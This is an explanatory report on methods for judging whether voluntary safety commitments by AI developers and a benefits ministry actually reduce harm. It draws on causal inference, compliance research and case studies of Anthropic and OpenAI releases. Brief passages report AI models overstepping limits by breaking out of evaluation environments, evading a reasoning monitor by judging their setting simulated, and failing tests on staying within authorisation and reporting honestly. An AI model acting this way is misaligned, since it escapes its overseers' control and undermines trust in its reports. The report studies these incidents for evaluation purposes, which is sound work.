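| 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 | With only three incidents, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000 |
| 7 runs in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million | About 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access |

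None of these rates uses the best measure of exposure, which is the number of runs in which the internet connection was open. Anthropic's July report gives the number of runs in which Claude *could* have obtained access, which may be far larger. If the connection was open in 600 of them, six break-ins would be a rate of one in 100 runs. The runs in question also involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each, so a rate per hour would be different again.

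The count of incidents is uncertain too. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like. In a separate check, Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed one of the incidents because the model's reasoning led them to classify its environment as simulated. A language model searching old transcripts could make the same mistake.

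Anthropic also ran several models in a simulated version of one of the incidents, where every run gave the model a chance to do harm. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These rates are more informative about the models than the figure of one in 23,500. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one. All four incidents involved models running without their usual cyber safeguards, so none of these rates applies to ordinary customers.

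Other organisations have disclosed less. In August METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but its statement did not include the number of runs scanned. That number matters because, with a reliable detector, 3,000 clean runs would put the upper limit on the rate of such hacking at one in 1,000, while 30 would put it at one in ten.

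## Comparing with what would have happened without the commitments

Suppose the ministry wrongly suspended benefits 900 times in the year before it promised impact assessments and 600 times in the year after. The auditor counted the suspensions the same way in both years, and the ministry handled 100,000 claims in each, so the drop isn't due to a change in counting or in the number of claims. The auditor still doesn't know how much of the drop the promise caused.

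Statisticians describe this problem with *potential outcomes*. Let Y(1) be the number of wrongful suspensions if the ministry makes the promise, and Y(0) the number in the same year if it doesn't. Then:

effect of the promise = Y(1) − Y(0)

The ministry made the promise, so Y(1) is 600. Nobody can observe Y(0), because nobody can rerun the year without the promise. An evaluator has to estimate it from other figures, such as the ministry's own from earlier years or those of a ministry that promised nothing.

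### No commitment is not the same as no deployment

People often confuse Y(0) with what would have happened without the AI system. Suppose we somehow knew all three figures for the fraud system:

| Situation | Wrongful suspensions in the year |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide without the system | 1,500 |
| The ministry uses the system but promises nothing | 800 |
| The ministry uses the system and makes the promise | 600 |

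The promise prevented 200 wrongful suspensions, so an official who cited the drop from 1,500 to 600 as proof that safety promises work would overstate this promise's effect more than fourfold. If caseworkers alone would have made only 400 wrongful suspensions, the promise would still have prevented 200, but claimants would have been better off without the system.

A commitment can also prevent a deployment. If the ministry abandons a dangerous system before launch because of an assessment, that system never appears among the 430. The evaluator should ask for a list of abandoned projects, since stopping one of them may have been the commitment's greatest benefit.

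Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with human drivers, so its figures concern the effect of deployment. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over that distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) implies about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

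The expected number depends on how the company estimates human crashes. Waymo uses police records and mileage data from the areas where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adds injury crashes that were not reported to the police, which the US road safety regulator estimates at 32% of the total. In data up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.91 for humans, a rate 82% lower. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.66, and Waymo's would be 73% lower.

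The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a 68% lower crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles. The IIHS study counted all crashes that a driver would probably have reported to the police, so its result doesn't contradict Waymo's figure for injuries. The researchers had to judge which crashes met that standard, but Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes and would have needed about 203 to match the human rate.

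The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average local driver is strong. It does not show how they compare with an attentive driver in a new car, and the human mileage data are too coarse to adjust for time of day. It also does not measure the effect of any safety commitment. If Waymo promised to test every software update before release, an evaluator measuring the effect of that promise would have to compare its cars with the same cars running untested updates.

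### One set of figures, several answers

Suppose some AI companies sign a commitment to publish a safety report with every release, and others do not. An evaluator counts the share of releases that came with a report:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| Others | 20% | 45% | +25 points |

Signatories rose from 40% to 80% after making the commitment, which suggests an effect of 40 points. This estimate is correct only if they would have stayed at 40% without the commitment. That is hard to believe, since non-signatories also rose, from 20% to 45%, perhaps because customers had started asking for safety reports.

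Comparing signatories with the others after the signing gives 35 points (80 − 45). But signatories were already 20 points ahead before they signed. In general:

difference between the groups = effect on signatories + gap that would have existed anyway

The second term is *selection bias*. It arises because companies choose whether to sign, and those that sign may differ from those that don't.

A *difference-in-differences* comparison subtracts the others' change from the signatories' change, which gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. This removes any fixed gap between the groups and any trend they share. The comparison depends on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without the commitment, the signatories' average would have changed by as much as the others' did. If so, the signatories would have reached 65% without the commitment, and the commitment accounts for the remaining 15 points.

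Nobody can test this assumption directly, because it concerns what signatories would have done without the commitments. The evaluator can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. If signatories were already improving faster, they would probably have continued to, which would make the 15-point estimate too high.

The assumption also depends on how one measures change. The others' share rose by 25 points, but it also more than doubled. Had the signatories' share grown by the same proportion, it would have reached 90%:

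| Assumption about signatories without the commitment | Their share would have been | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| They would not have changed | 40% | +40 points |
| They would have matched the others | 45% | +35 points |
| Same rise in percentage points | 65% | +15 points |
| Same rise in the odds of publishing | 69% | +11 points |
| Same proportional rise | 90% | −10 points |

Under the last assumption, the commitment made things worse. The final three rows differ because the groups started from different levels, so the best remedy is to find comparison companies that also started near 40%. If there are none, the evaluator should choose a scale before seeing the results, then also report the results on the other scales.

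Difference-in-differences can also underestimate the effect. Suppose 10 of the other companies' 25 points came from copying the signatories. Without the commitment, the shared trend would have been 15 points, so the effect on signatories would be 25. The estimate is also too low if signatories started publishing reports while they were still negotiating the commitment, because the "before" figure then includes part of the commitment's effect.

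### Time series and thresholds

If there is no comparison group but there are many measurements over time, the evaluator can use an *interrupted time series*, which means fitting a trend to the period before the commitment, extending it, and checking whether the later figures depart from it. Suppose the ministry had 1,100 wrongful suspensions three years ago, 1,000 two years ago, 900 last year and 600 this year. The trend predicts 800 for this year, so the evaluator can credit the promise with 200 of the 300 fewer suspensions since last year.

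Three annual figures are too few to establish a trend, but monthly figures would give the evaluator 36. They would also show whether the fall began with the promise or some months later, when the ministry hired more caseworkers. If both happened in the same month, the evaluator can't separate their effects using the series. A better complaints form introduced that month would also distort the result.

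Organisations often make commitments after an unusually bad year. If a scandal had pushed wrongful suspensions up to 900 from a normal level of about 600, the number would probably have fallen back without any commitment. An evaluator with only two years of data could easily credit the commitment with the fall.

AI developers are harder to study this way because a company may release only a few major models a year. In the months after the first companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, they also faced new competitors and possible new laws, so a change in their behaviour could have had several causes.

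Another design uses rules that apply only above a threshold. Suppose the ministry had to assess every system that handles more than 10,000 cases a year. Systems with 9,900 and 10,100 cases are probably similar, so a sudden difference in harm at the threshold would be good evidence that the assessments had an effect. Statisticians call this design a *regression discontinuity*. The estimate applies only to systems near the threshold, and a portfolio of 430 may have only a few.

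The design fails if staff can choose which side of the threshold a system falls on, for example by capping a risky system at 9,900 cases. The US Department of Energy relabelled both of its high-impact uses, which shows how easily an organisation can move deployments out of a rule's scope, whatever its reasons. The evaluator can check whether unusually many systems sit just below the threshold. The design also fails if another requirement, such as a security review, starts at the same threshold.

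The threshold in the White House commitments is of little use for this comparison. Wang and colleagues note that the version companies signed in September 2023 covers models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. The models above the threshold are therefore new flagships, which differ from the models below it in power, publicity and staffing. All of these affect how carefully a company tests and documents a model.

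### Why AI companies are hard to compare

Comparing signatories with non-signatories gives weak evidence, because there are very few leading AI developers and nearly all of them have signed something. Suppose there are six such companies and three sign. Even if the commitment did nothing, the signatories would show the three largest improvements one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. If five sign, the one that didn't would improve least one time in six by chance. Counting releases instead of companies hardly helps, because the same managers and safety staff handle all of a company's releases.

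All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had signed the White House commitments, so their study has no untreated group. It does contain two large gaps between groups of signatories, which a reader could mistake for effects:

| Group | Average score | Compared with | Average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% | The other ten companies | 40.7% | 33.7 points |
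| Companies that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% | Companies that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% | 24.4 points |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for safety work on the most capable models. Its six members at the time were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also all the July signatories except Inflection. The two gaps therefore largely reflect the same comparison. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the average of the companies that signed in September. One company's score isn't conclusive, but it is hard to explain if signing early raised the other companies' scores.

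The six members include some of the richest companies in the world, and they build the kind of models the commitments describe, while some September signatories hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues considered whether the July group scored higher because it had more time, but both groups had over 15 months before the scoring. They suspect the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

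About three of the 33.7 points come from how the researchers scored membership itself. One of the 30 indicators is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks. All six members passed it, largely because they were members, but only one of the other ten did.

The study also has no baseline. The researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the start of 2023, so a company that signed in July could get credit for steps it took months earlier. Apple, the last to sign, could get credit for 18 months of earlier work. Counting earlier work is reasonable for judging whether companies do what they promised, but it leaves no way to measure change.

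Companies that had not signed the White House commitments could have served as a comparison, but only briefly. Seven of them, including Mistral, xAI and Samsung, were among the 16 companies that first signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Those commitments overlap with the White House ones, which the first companies had signed ten months earlier. Even during those ten months, the seven could learn from the White House signatories. The Forum, for example, publishes technical reports that any company can read, partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments.

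Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done for each commitment, perhaps six months after signing, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed anything. A record of each company's practices on the day it signed would help even more. The evaluator could also compare practices within one company. If the company started testing for the risks named in the commitment but not for similar risks, the commitment is more likely to have caused the change. This avoids comparing a rich company with a poor one, but the company may have promised the tests it was already planning.

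### High compliance with undemanding promises

Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. The managerial school, which included Abram and Antonia Chayes, had found that states generally comply with treaties even though nobody punishes violations. It argued that states usually fall short because of ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes beyond their control, and that the best remedies are therefore more transparency, help for states that struggle, and better ways to settle disputes.

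Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but dispute what follows from this. They compare treaties to the music a school orchestra chooses. If a school cuts rehearsals by 75% and its orchestra makes no more mistakes than before, rehearsals may be useless, or the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

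Downs and colleagues therefore want to know a treaty's *depth*, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody observes what states would have done, they suggest using the situation at signing, or the trend up to then, as a rough substitute. They argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. In their model of two countries with 100% tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Those numbers depend on the values they chose for the model, but their argument relies only on larger cuts needing stronger enforcement.

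Most of their examples are shallow treaties. A 1972 arms agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction. A later one allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and several of its members broke it.

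The managerial school has some good replies. Downs and colleagues concede that some arms treaties around the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement, including one that reduced nuclear warheads by about 40%, but they argue that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the earlier trend is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. That may be right, but critics who can revise the counterfactual whenever a treaty looks deep are hard to prove wrong. Downs and colleagues also admit that misleading compliance statistics don't prove that enforcement matters. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, a later work by Downs, notes that the spread of cooperation in fields from security to human rights had led many scholars to question the value of enforcement. More cooperation doesn't settle the dispute either, because states may still be choosing the easy agreements.

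A shallow promise can also have a large effect if things would otherwise have got worse. Suppose competition would have led AI companies to halve their safety testing. A promise to continue testing as before would then prevent a lot of harm, even though its depth, measured from current practice, would be zero.

For an auditor, the argument matters mainly when a criterion is easy to meet. The White House signatories' perfect record of reporting what their models can do is almost no evidence that the commitments changed anything, because such reports help sales anyway. The White House said that the companies had chosen to act on the commitments "immediately", which suggests that much of the work was already under way. The auditor can record what the organisation was doing just before each promise. If the ministry already assessed 70% of its high-impact systems before launch, 80% compliance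 is a gain of at most 10 percentage points on past practice.

The managerial school's explanation of violations also fits some AI cases. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about ambiguous wording, and Inflection may have lacked the staff or technology to build a watermarking system. But ambiguity can also be useful to a company that wants flexibility, and a compliance score won't show whether the wording was ambiguous by accident or by design.

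### What Responsible Care changed

Evaluators have much better data on the chemical industry. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, when public trust had collapsed after disasters such as the plant accident that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required practices such as having a programme to reduce waste, but did not set any level of pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled no members for falling short.

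In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions figures that American law requires factories to report, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry.

Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were firms that polluted more. The opposite seems to have happened with the White House AI commitments, where the companies with the best documented practices signed first. A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore make Responsible Care look worse than it was, and would probably make the AI commitments look better than they were.

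Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, and only non-members sped up their reductions after 1990. A before-and-after comparison would miss this difference and suggest a great success, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between firms. The members' disadvantage was then no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. They conclude that the programme probably didn't speed up members' improvement, but are more cautious about saying it slowed them down. The programme may also have helped by drawing attention to non-members, in which case comparing the two groups would understate its benefits.

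Later researchers tried to correct for firms' decisions to join by using *instrumental variables*. An instrument is something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other connection with the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used the characteristics of a firm's other plants, among other instruments. They estimated that Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The weak point is the instrument, because if careless managers make all of a firm's plants dirtier, the other plants' characteristics are connected with this plant's pollution even without the programme.

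The same two researchers found a much better result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used instrumental variables to estimate that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with non-members that had similar measured characteristics, they estimated that it prevented only 0.66, less than a quarter as many. The programme may well have reduced accidents while doing nothing for routine pollution, so an evaluator who measured only one of them would have misjudged the programme as a whole.

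The programme may also have helped its members while doing little for the public. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that after the industry set up its self-regulatory body, an accident at one firm did less damage to other firms. An industry worried about its shared reputation would want that result, but it could happen without any fall in pollution.

Research on other voluntary pollution programmes is just as divided. Innes and Sam (2008) describe a dispute over 33/50, a programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. One study found that it significantly reduced pollution, but a later one argued that the effect vanished after allowing for changes over time that affected all firms. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers find such programmes quite effective, while others find them useless or even harmful.

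King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation might need informed outsiders to check on members and impose sanctions. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, which allowed researchers to test part of this idea.

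*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Either study could have missed a small effect, and the certification they studied lacked the serious penalties that King and Lenox also proposed. Still, a ministry that hires outside certifiers for its 60 high-impact systems shouldn't assume that fewer people will wrongly lose their benefits.

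## Tracing causes when there is no comparison group

Without a good comparison group, evaluators can study individual decisions. They work out what evidence a decision would have left if the commitment had influenced it, look for that evidence, and check whether another explanation fits it better. This can show whether a commitment changed a particular release, but it can't estimate an average effect as difference-in-differences does.

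### From a promise to less harm

A *theory of change* sets out, step by step, how an action is supposed to lead to a result. Suppose one of the ministry's high-impact systems ranks applications for home care by urgency. While preparing the promised impact assessment, staff found that the system ranked people with dementia too low, and the ministry delayed the launch by two months to fix it. If the promise was responsible, the auditor should find evidence at every link:

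| Link | Evidence to expect | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to rule | An instruction, dated after the promise, that no high-impact system may launch without an assessment | The ministry already had this rule |
| Rule to test | Test results from before the launch date was final | Staff ran the test for another reason, such as a supplier's contract |
| Test to decision | Minutes in which the official discusses the result | The official had already delayed the launch to save money |
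| Decision to altered release | Two versions of the software, with the fault only in the first | The team never installed the fix |
| Altered release to less harm | Shorter waits for urgent applicants with dementia | Caseworkers ignore the ranking |

A commitment can also distort the test that triggers it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this problem in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had done so. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, confirms in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt enormous pressure of this kind, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

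### Contribution analysis

The evaluator John Mayne developed *contribution analysis* for programmes that are only one of several influences on a result. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, sets out six steps, which the ministry's auditor could follow like this:

1. Set out the attribution problem. Urgent applicants now wait less, and the auditor wants to know whether the promise contributed. The auditor lists other possible causes, such as the 50 extra carers the ministry hired that year, and decides what evidence would be convincing.
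2. Develop a theory of change and identify the risks to it, as in the table.
3. Gather the existing evidence on each link, such as the assessment, the minutes and the waiting times.
4. Assemble the contribution story and look for its weak points. Here the weakest is the last link, because extra carers would also shorten waits.
5. Seek out more evidence on the weak points. Extra carers should have helped everyone, while the fix should mainly have helped people with dementia. If the ministry kept the faulty version, the auditor can also run it on this year's applications and count how many people it would have ranked too low.
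6. Revise the story, and repeat the earlier steps if it still has gaps.

In a later text, reproduced in BetterEvaluation's *Remembering John Mayne*, Mayne adds some useful questions, including whether the effort was proportionate to the expected result. For example, a form that takes an hour to fill in is unlikely to have cut wrongful suspensions by a third.

TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing*, a guide from a British centre for evidence on higher education, quotes a standard that Befani and Mayne proposed in 2014. Under this standard, an evaluator can reasonably conclude that a programme was a "contributory cause" if the evidence confirms the steps and assumptions in the theory of change and the evaluator has accounted for the other major influences. This doesn't show how much the programme contributed. The conclusion also depends heavily on how hard the evaluator looked for rival explanations,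 since an organisation can tell a plausible story about almost any success.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

*Process tracing* is a more exacting way to choose between rival explanations of a single case. For each piece of evidence, the evaluator considers how likely it would be to exist if the commitment had mattered, and how likely if it hadn't. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test on this basis:

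| Test | Example from the home-care launch | If the auditor finds it | If the auditor doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A press release about the delay praises the ministry's commitment to safety | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Hoop | The official received the test result before delaying the launch | The explanation survives, with a little more support | The explanation is almost certainly wrong |
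| Smoking gun | An email in which the project manager asks to launch on time and the official refuses, citing the promise | Strong support | Some doubt, since people often settle such things in conversation |
| Doubly decisive | A form, compulsory for every delay and completed that day, gives the failed assessment as the only reason | The explanation is almost certainly right | If the form gives a different reason, the explanation is almost certainly wrong |

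Doubly decisive evidence is rare, so an auditor more often has to combine several hoop tests, which eliminate weak explanations, with one or two smoking guns.

The same reasoning works with numbers. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% probability that the promise caused the delay. The auditor thinks there is a 60% chance of finding the email if it did, and a 10% chance if it didn't, because an official might cite the promise to justify a delay she wanted for other reasons. The email is then six times as likely if the promise mattered. By Bayes' rule, finding it raises the probability to:

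(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%

If a proper search finds no such email, the probability falls to 0.20/0.65, or 31%. In a hoop test, by contrast, failing changes the probability more than passing does. If the chance of passing is 95% when the claim is true and 50% when it is false, passing raises the probability only from 50% to 66%, but failing cuts it to 9%.

These inputs are judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. An auditor who started at 20% would reach only 60% after finding the email. One who started at 50% but raised the 10% to 30%, thinking that officials often use safety as an excuse, would reach 67%. Two people should therefore write down their estimates before the search, and the audit should publish both sets. The auditor also shouldn't count the same evidence twice. A second email would raise 86% to 97% if it were independent of the first,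 but by much less if the same official wrote both.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 has a deployment standard, which makes it harder to misuse a model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a security standard, which makes it harder to steal the model's weights. Anthropic explained when it activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 that the policy required these safeguards if a model reached the relevant threshold, or if the company had not established that the model was far enough below it.

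The public record supports several links. The promise came before the safeguards, as a hoop test requires. The policy dates from September 2023, and the version history kept by Anthropic (2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 for classifiers that would check requests and answers in real time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had determined that this was necessary. Its stated reasons were to have the protections ready before the policy might require them and to start improving them early.

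Anthropic next tested the new models. According to its *System Card* (2025), one internal team wrote a Capability Report on them and another criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decided which safeguards each model needed. Claude Opus 4 did much better than its predecessor on tests related to biological weapons, and the company couldn't rule out that it needed ASL-3 safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less. Anthropic launched Opus 4 with the new safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them, as one would expect if the policy guided the decision. But a cautious company with no policy might also have protected only its strongest model, so this is far from conclusive evidence that the policy caused the decision.

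The safeguards changed the product. When Anthropic reran its biology-related test prompts with them in place, they blocked every harmful answer. Across all subjects in that set of tests, the share of harmless responses rose from 98.43% to 98.76%. But the evidence that changing the release reduced harm remains weak. Nobody knows whether anyone would have used Opus 4 to make a weapon. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial.

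The best evidence that the policy mattered is Karnofsky's own account. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have reached the same level of resistance to jailbreaks for the uses the safeguards target. He explains, plausibly, that researchers prioritised the classifiers because of the policy, and that running them required many departments with other priorities to cooperate on everything from customers' complaints to partners that host the models. Anthropic (2026) also concluded in its review that the policy had led to stronger safeguards.

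Three rival explanations need checking:

- Law is the weakest. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect only later, though Anthropic may have wanted to prepare for them.
- Customers are also an unlikely reason for the classifiers, which cost computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. They are a better explanation for some of the security work, since business customers often ask for security certificates.
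- Reputation is the hardest to exclude. A company whose leaders worry about dangerous AI might write a strict policy and also install strict safeguards, without the first causing the second. But embarrassment at breaking a published promise is part of how Karnofsky expected such policies to work, so only a desire to look safe *in general* counts as a rival.

An internal document could be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. The Capability Report would show what the model could do, but Anthropic had decided to add the protections before the report was final. The auditor should ask for the record of that earlier decision, made after Sonnet 3.7. If somebody proposed launching the next model without classifiers and a manager refused because of the policy, that would be close to conclusive evidence that the policy affected the decision. If the recorded discussion was only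 about the company's image, the policy probably mattered less.

Without that record, suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that the policy mattered, and thinks Karnofsky's account and the different treatment of the two models are each twice as likely if it did as if it didn't. The odds that it mattered become 4 to 1, or 80%. That is probably a little high, because both pieces of evidence come from Anthropic.

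The security standard should be judged separately. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activation, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard covered. Previously, the explicit exclusion covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but its security may not have met the old wording. If so, the company changed the promise to fit its safeguards. A readiness review from before 14 May would help show whether this happened. Karnofsky calls the policy's effect on security mixed. It increased investment, but staff disagreed about what the standard required, and he worries that the company neglected more ordinary improvements.

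### OpenAI's rewrite before the release of Astra

The causes of OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 are harder to trace, because the company had announced only 16 days earlier that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Astra clearly warranted its Critical rating. *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

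OpenAI changed its plans. It paused some training and, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced, released the model first to a limited set of organisations. The framework's rule on Critical models may have caused these changes, but the Hugging Face break-out a few weeks earlier gave OpenAI a strong reason to slow down anyway. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, so the break-out better explains the new monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing costs.

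The auditor would first establish which text was in force on 3 September, and then compare the date OpenAI wrote down what a Critical model needed with the date its engineers built the safeguards. If the engineers spent weeks meeting a standard that was already written, the commitment probably changed the release. If OpenAI wrote the standard around safeguards they had already built, the commitment probably changed little. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's narrower reading of a clause left the release as it was.

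Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users. This is strong evidence that a test changed a decision, since giving up a flagship launch is expensive. It is weaker evidence that a public commitment did, because version 2 of the framework tracks biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement risks, so the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed may have been purely internal.

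### Hand-picked cases and interested witnesses

Critics can object that evaluators trace the cases with the clearest evidence, which may also be the cases where the commitment worked. The ASL-3 decision is easy to study partly because Anthropic wanted people to read about it. One clear case is enough to show that a commitment *can* change a release, and Karnofsky himself calls this one a "proof of concept". To learn how often this happens, the auditor has to list every decision the commitment could have affected, including abandoned projects, and pick cases from the list at random. The auditor should also trace some cases where a test found a problem but the launch went ahead unchanged.

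The other objection is that insiders supply most of the story. Karnofsky helped invent policies of this kind and has a stake in their success. But he was arguing for dropping much of the old policy, and he admits that it put pressure on risk assessments and that he is unsure whether the jailbreak work was worth the effort. Those admissions make his account more credible, but they don't replace documents from the time. The auditor can also interview people who lost the argument, such as the manager whose launch slipped, because they have less reason to praise the policy. Staff who expect an audit may start citing the commitment routinely in emails, so actions that required a sacrifice, such as cancelling a launch, are better evidence than what staff wrote.

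### From traced cases to the portfolio

Suppose the ministry's auditor picks 12 of the 48 assessed high-impact systems at random and traces the assessment's effect on each. The evidence strongly indicates that the assessment changed five of them before launch. It clearly changed nothing in four, and the other three are uncertain. The assessments therefore changed between 5 and 8 of the 12 sampled systems. After allowing for sampling error, they could have changed anywhere from 9 to 42 of all 48.

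That range is too wide for a headline percentage, but it supports the cautious conclusion that the assessments changed at least nine systems and left at least six as they were. The auditor can't tell from this how many people were protected, because one change may have shortened thousands of waits and another may have corrected a spelling mistake.

The traces may be more useful for working out under what conditions the promise has an effect. If the assessment started months before launch in all five successes, but after the ministry had announced the launch date in all four failures, timing is a likely reason for the difference. The auditor can test this by predicting the results for another six systems from their assessment start dates alone, and then tracing those systems.

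Tracing decisions at AI companies supports weaker conclusions, because the companies choose which decisions to document. From the cases here, an auditor could say that a published policy probably led one developer to add safeguards against weapons misuse, and that two developers changed or reinterpreted a commitment around the time of a release. The auditor could not responsibly use these cases to estimate the share of releases across the industry in which either happened.

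## Who audits, with what powers, and what follows from the findings

The ministry's auditor has so far read invoices, opened files, questioned staff and searched server logs. Each of these steps requires either a legal power or the ministry's permission. The auditor also needs money, technical skill, and enough independence to publish findings the ministry would rather keep quiet.

### Six kinds of auditor

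| Candidate | Access | Independence | Skill | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State audit office | Good inside government, usually poor at private companies | High, since the body under audit doesn't choose it | Strong on records, often needs technical help | Can demand records, but usually only recommends changes |
| Regulator | As much as its law provides | No fee from the company, but open to political pressure | Very uneven | Can often order changes or seek fines |
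| Hired audit firm | As much as the contract or a law provides | Weakest, because the company chooses and pays it | Strong on controls and evidence, weaker on AI models | None of its own |
| Evaluation organisation | As much as the developer agrees to | Mixed, because it needs the developer to invite it back | Strongest on AI models | None |
| Academics | Mostly public documents | High, unless the industry funds them | Strong on method | None |
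| Watchdog group | Public documents and leaks | No fee from the company, but often campaigns for a position | Good at reading promises closely | None, but can complain to a regulator |

A state audit office is a fairly easy choice for the ministry, because it already has a right to the ministry's records and can hire specialists to test the 60 high-impact systems. But it generally can't fine a ministry or order it to switch a system off, so it depends on parliament to press the minister.

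A private developer is harder to audit, because potential auditors tend to have either legal powers or technical skill, but not both. New York City's enforcement department could penalise employers, yet it found one problem where the state's auditors found at least 17. METR's evaluators understood OpenAI's models well enough to investigate the Hugging Face break-out, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. The Midas Project noticed the disputed cyber clause from public documents alone, but could not check what safeguards OpenAI had in place.

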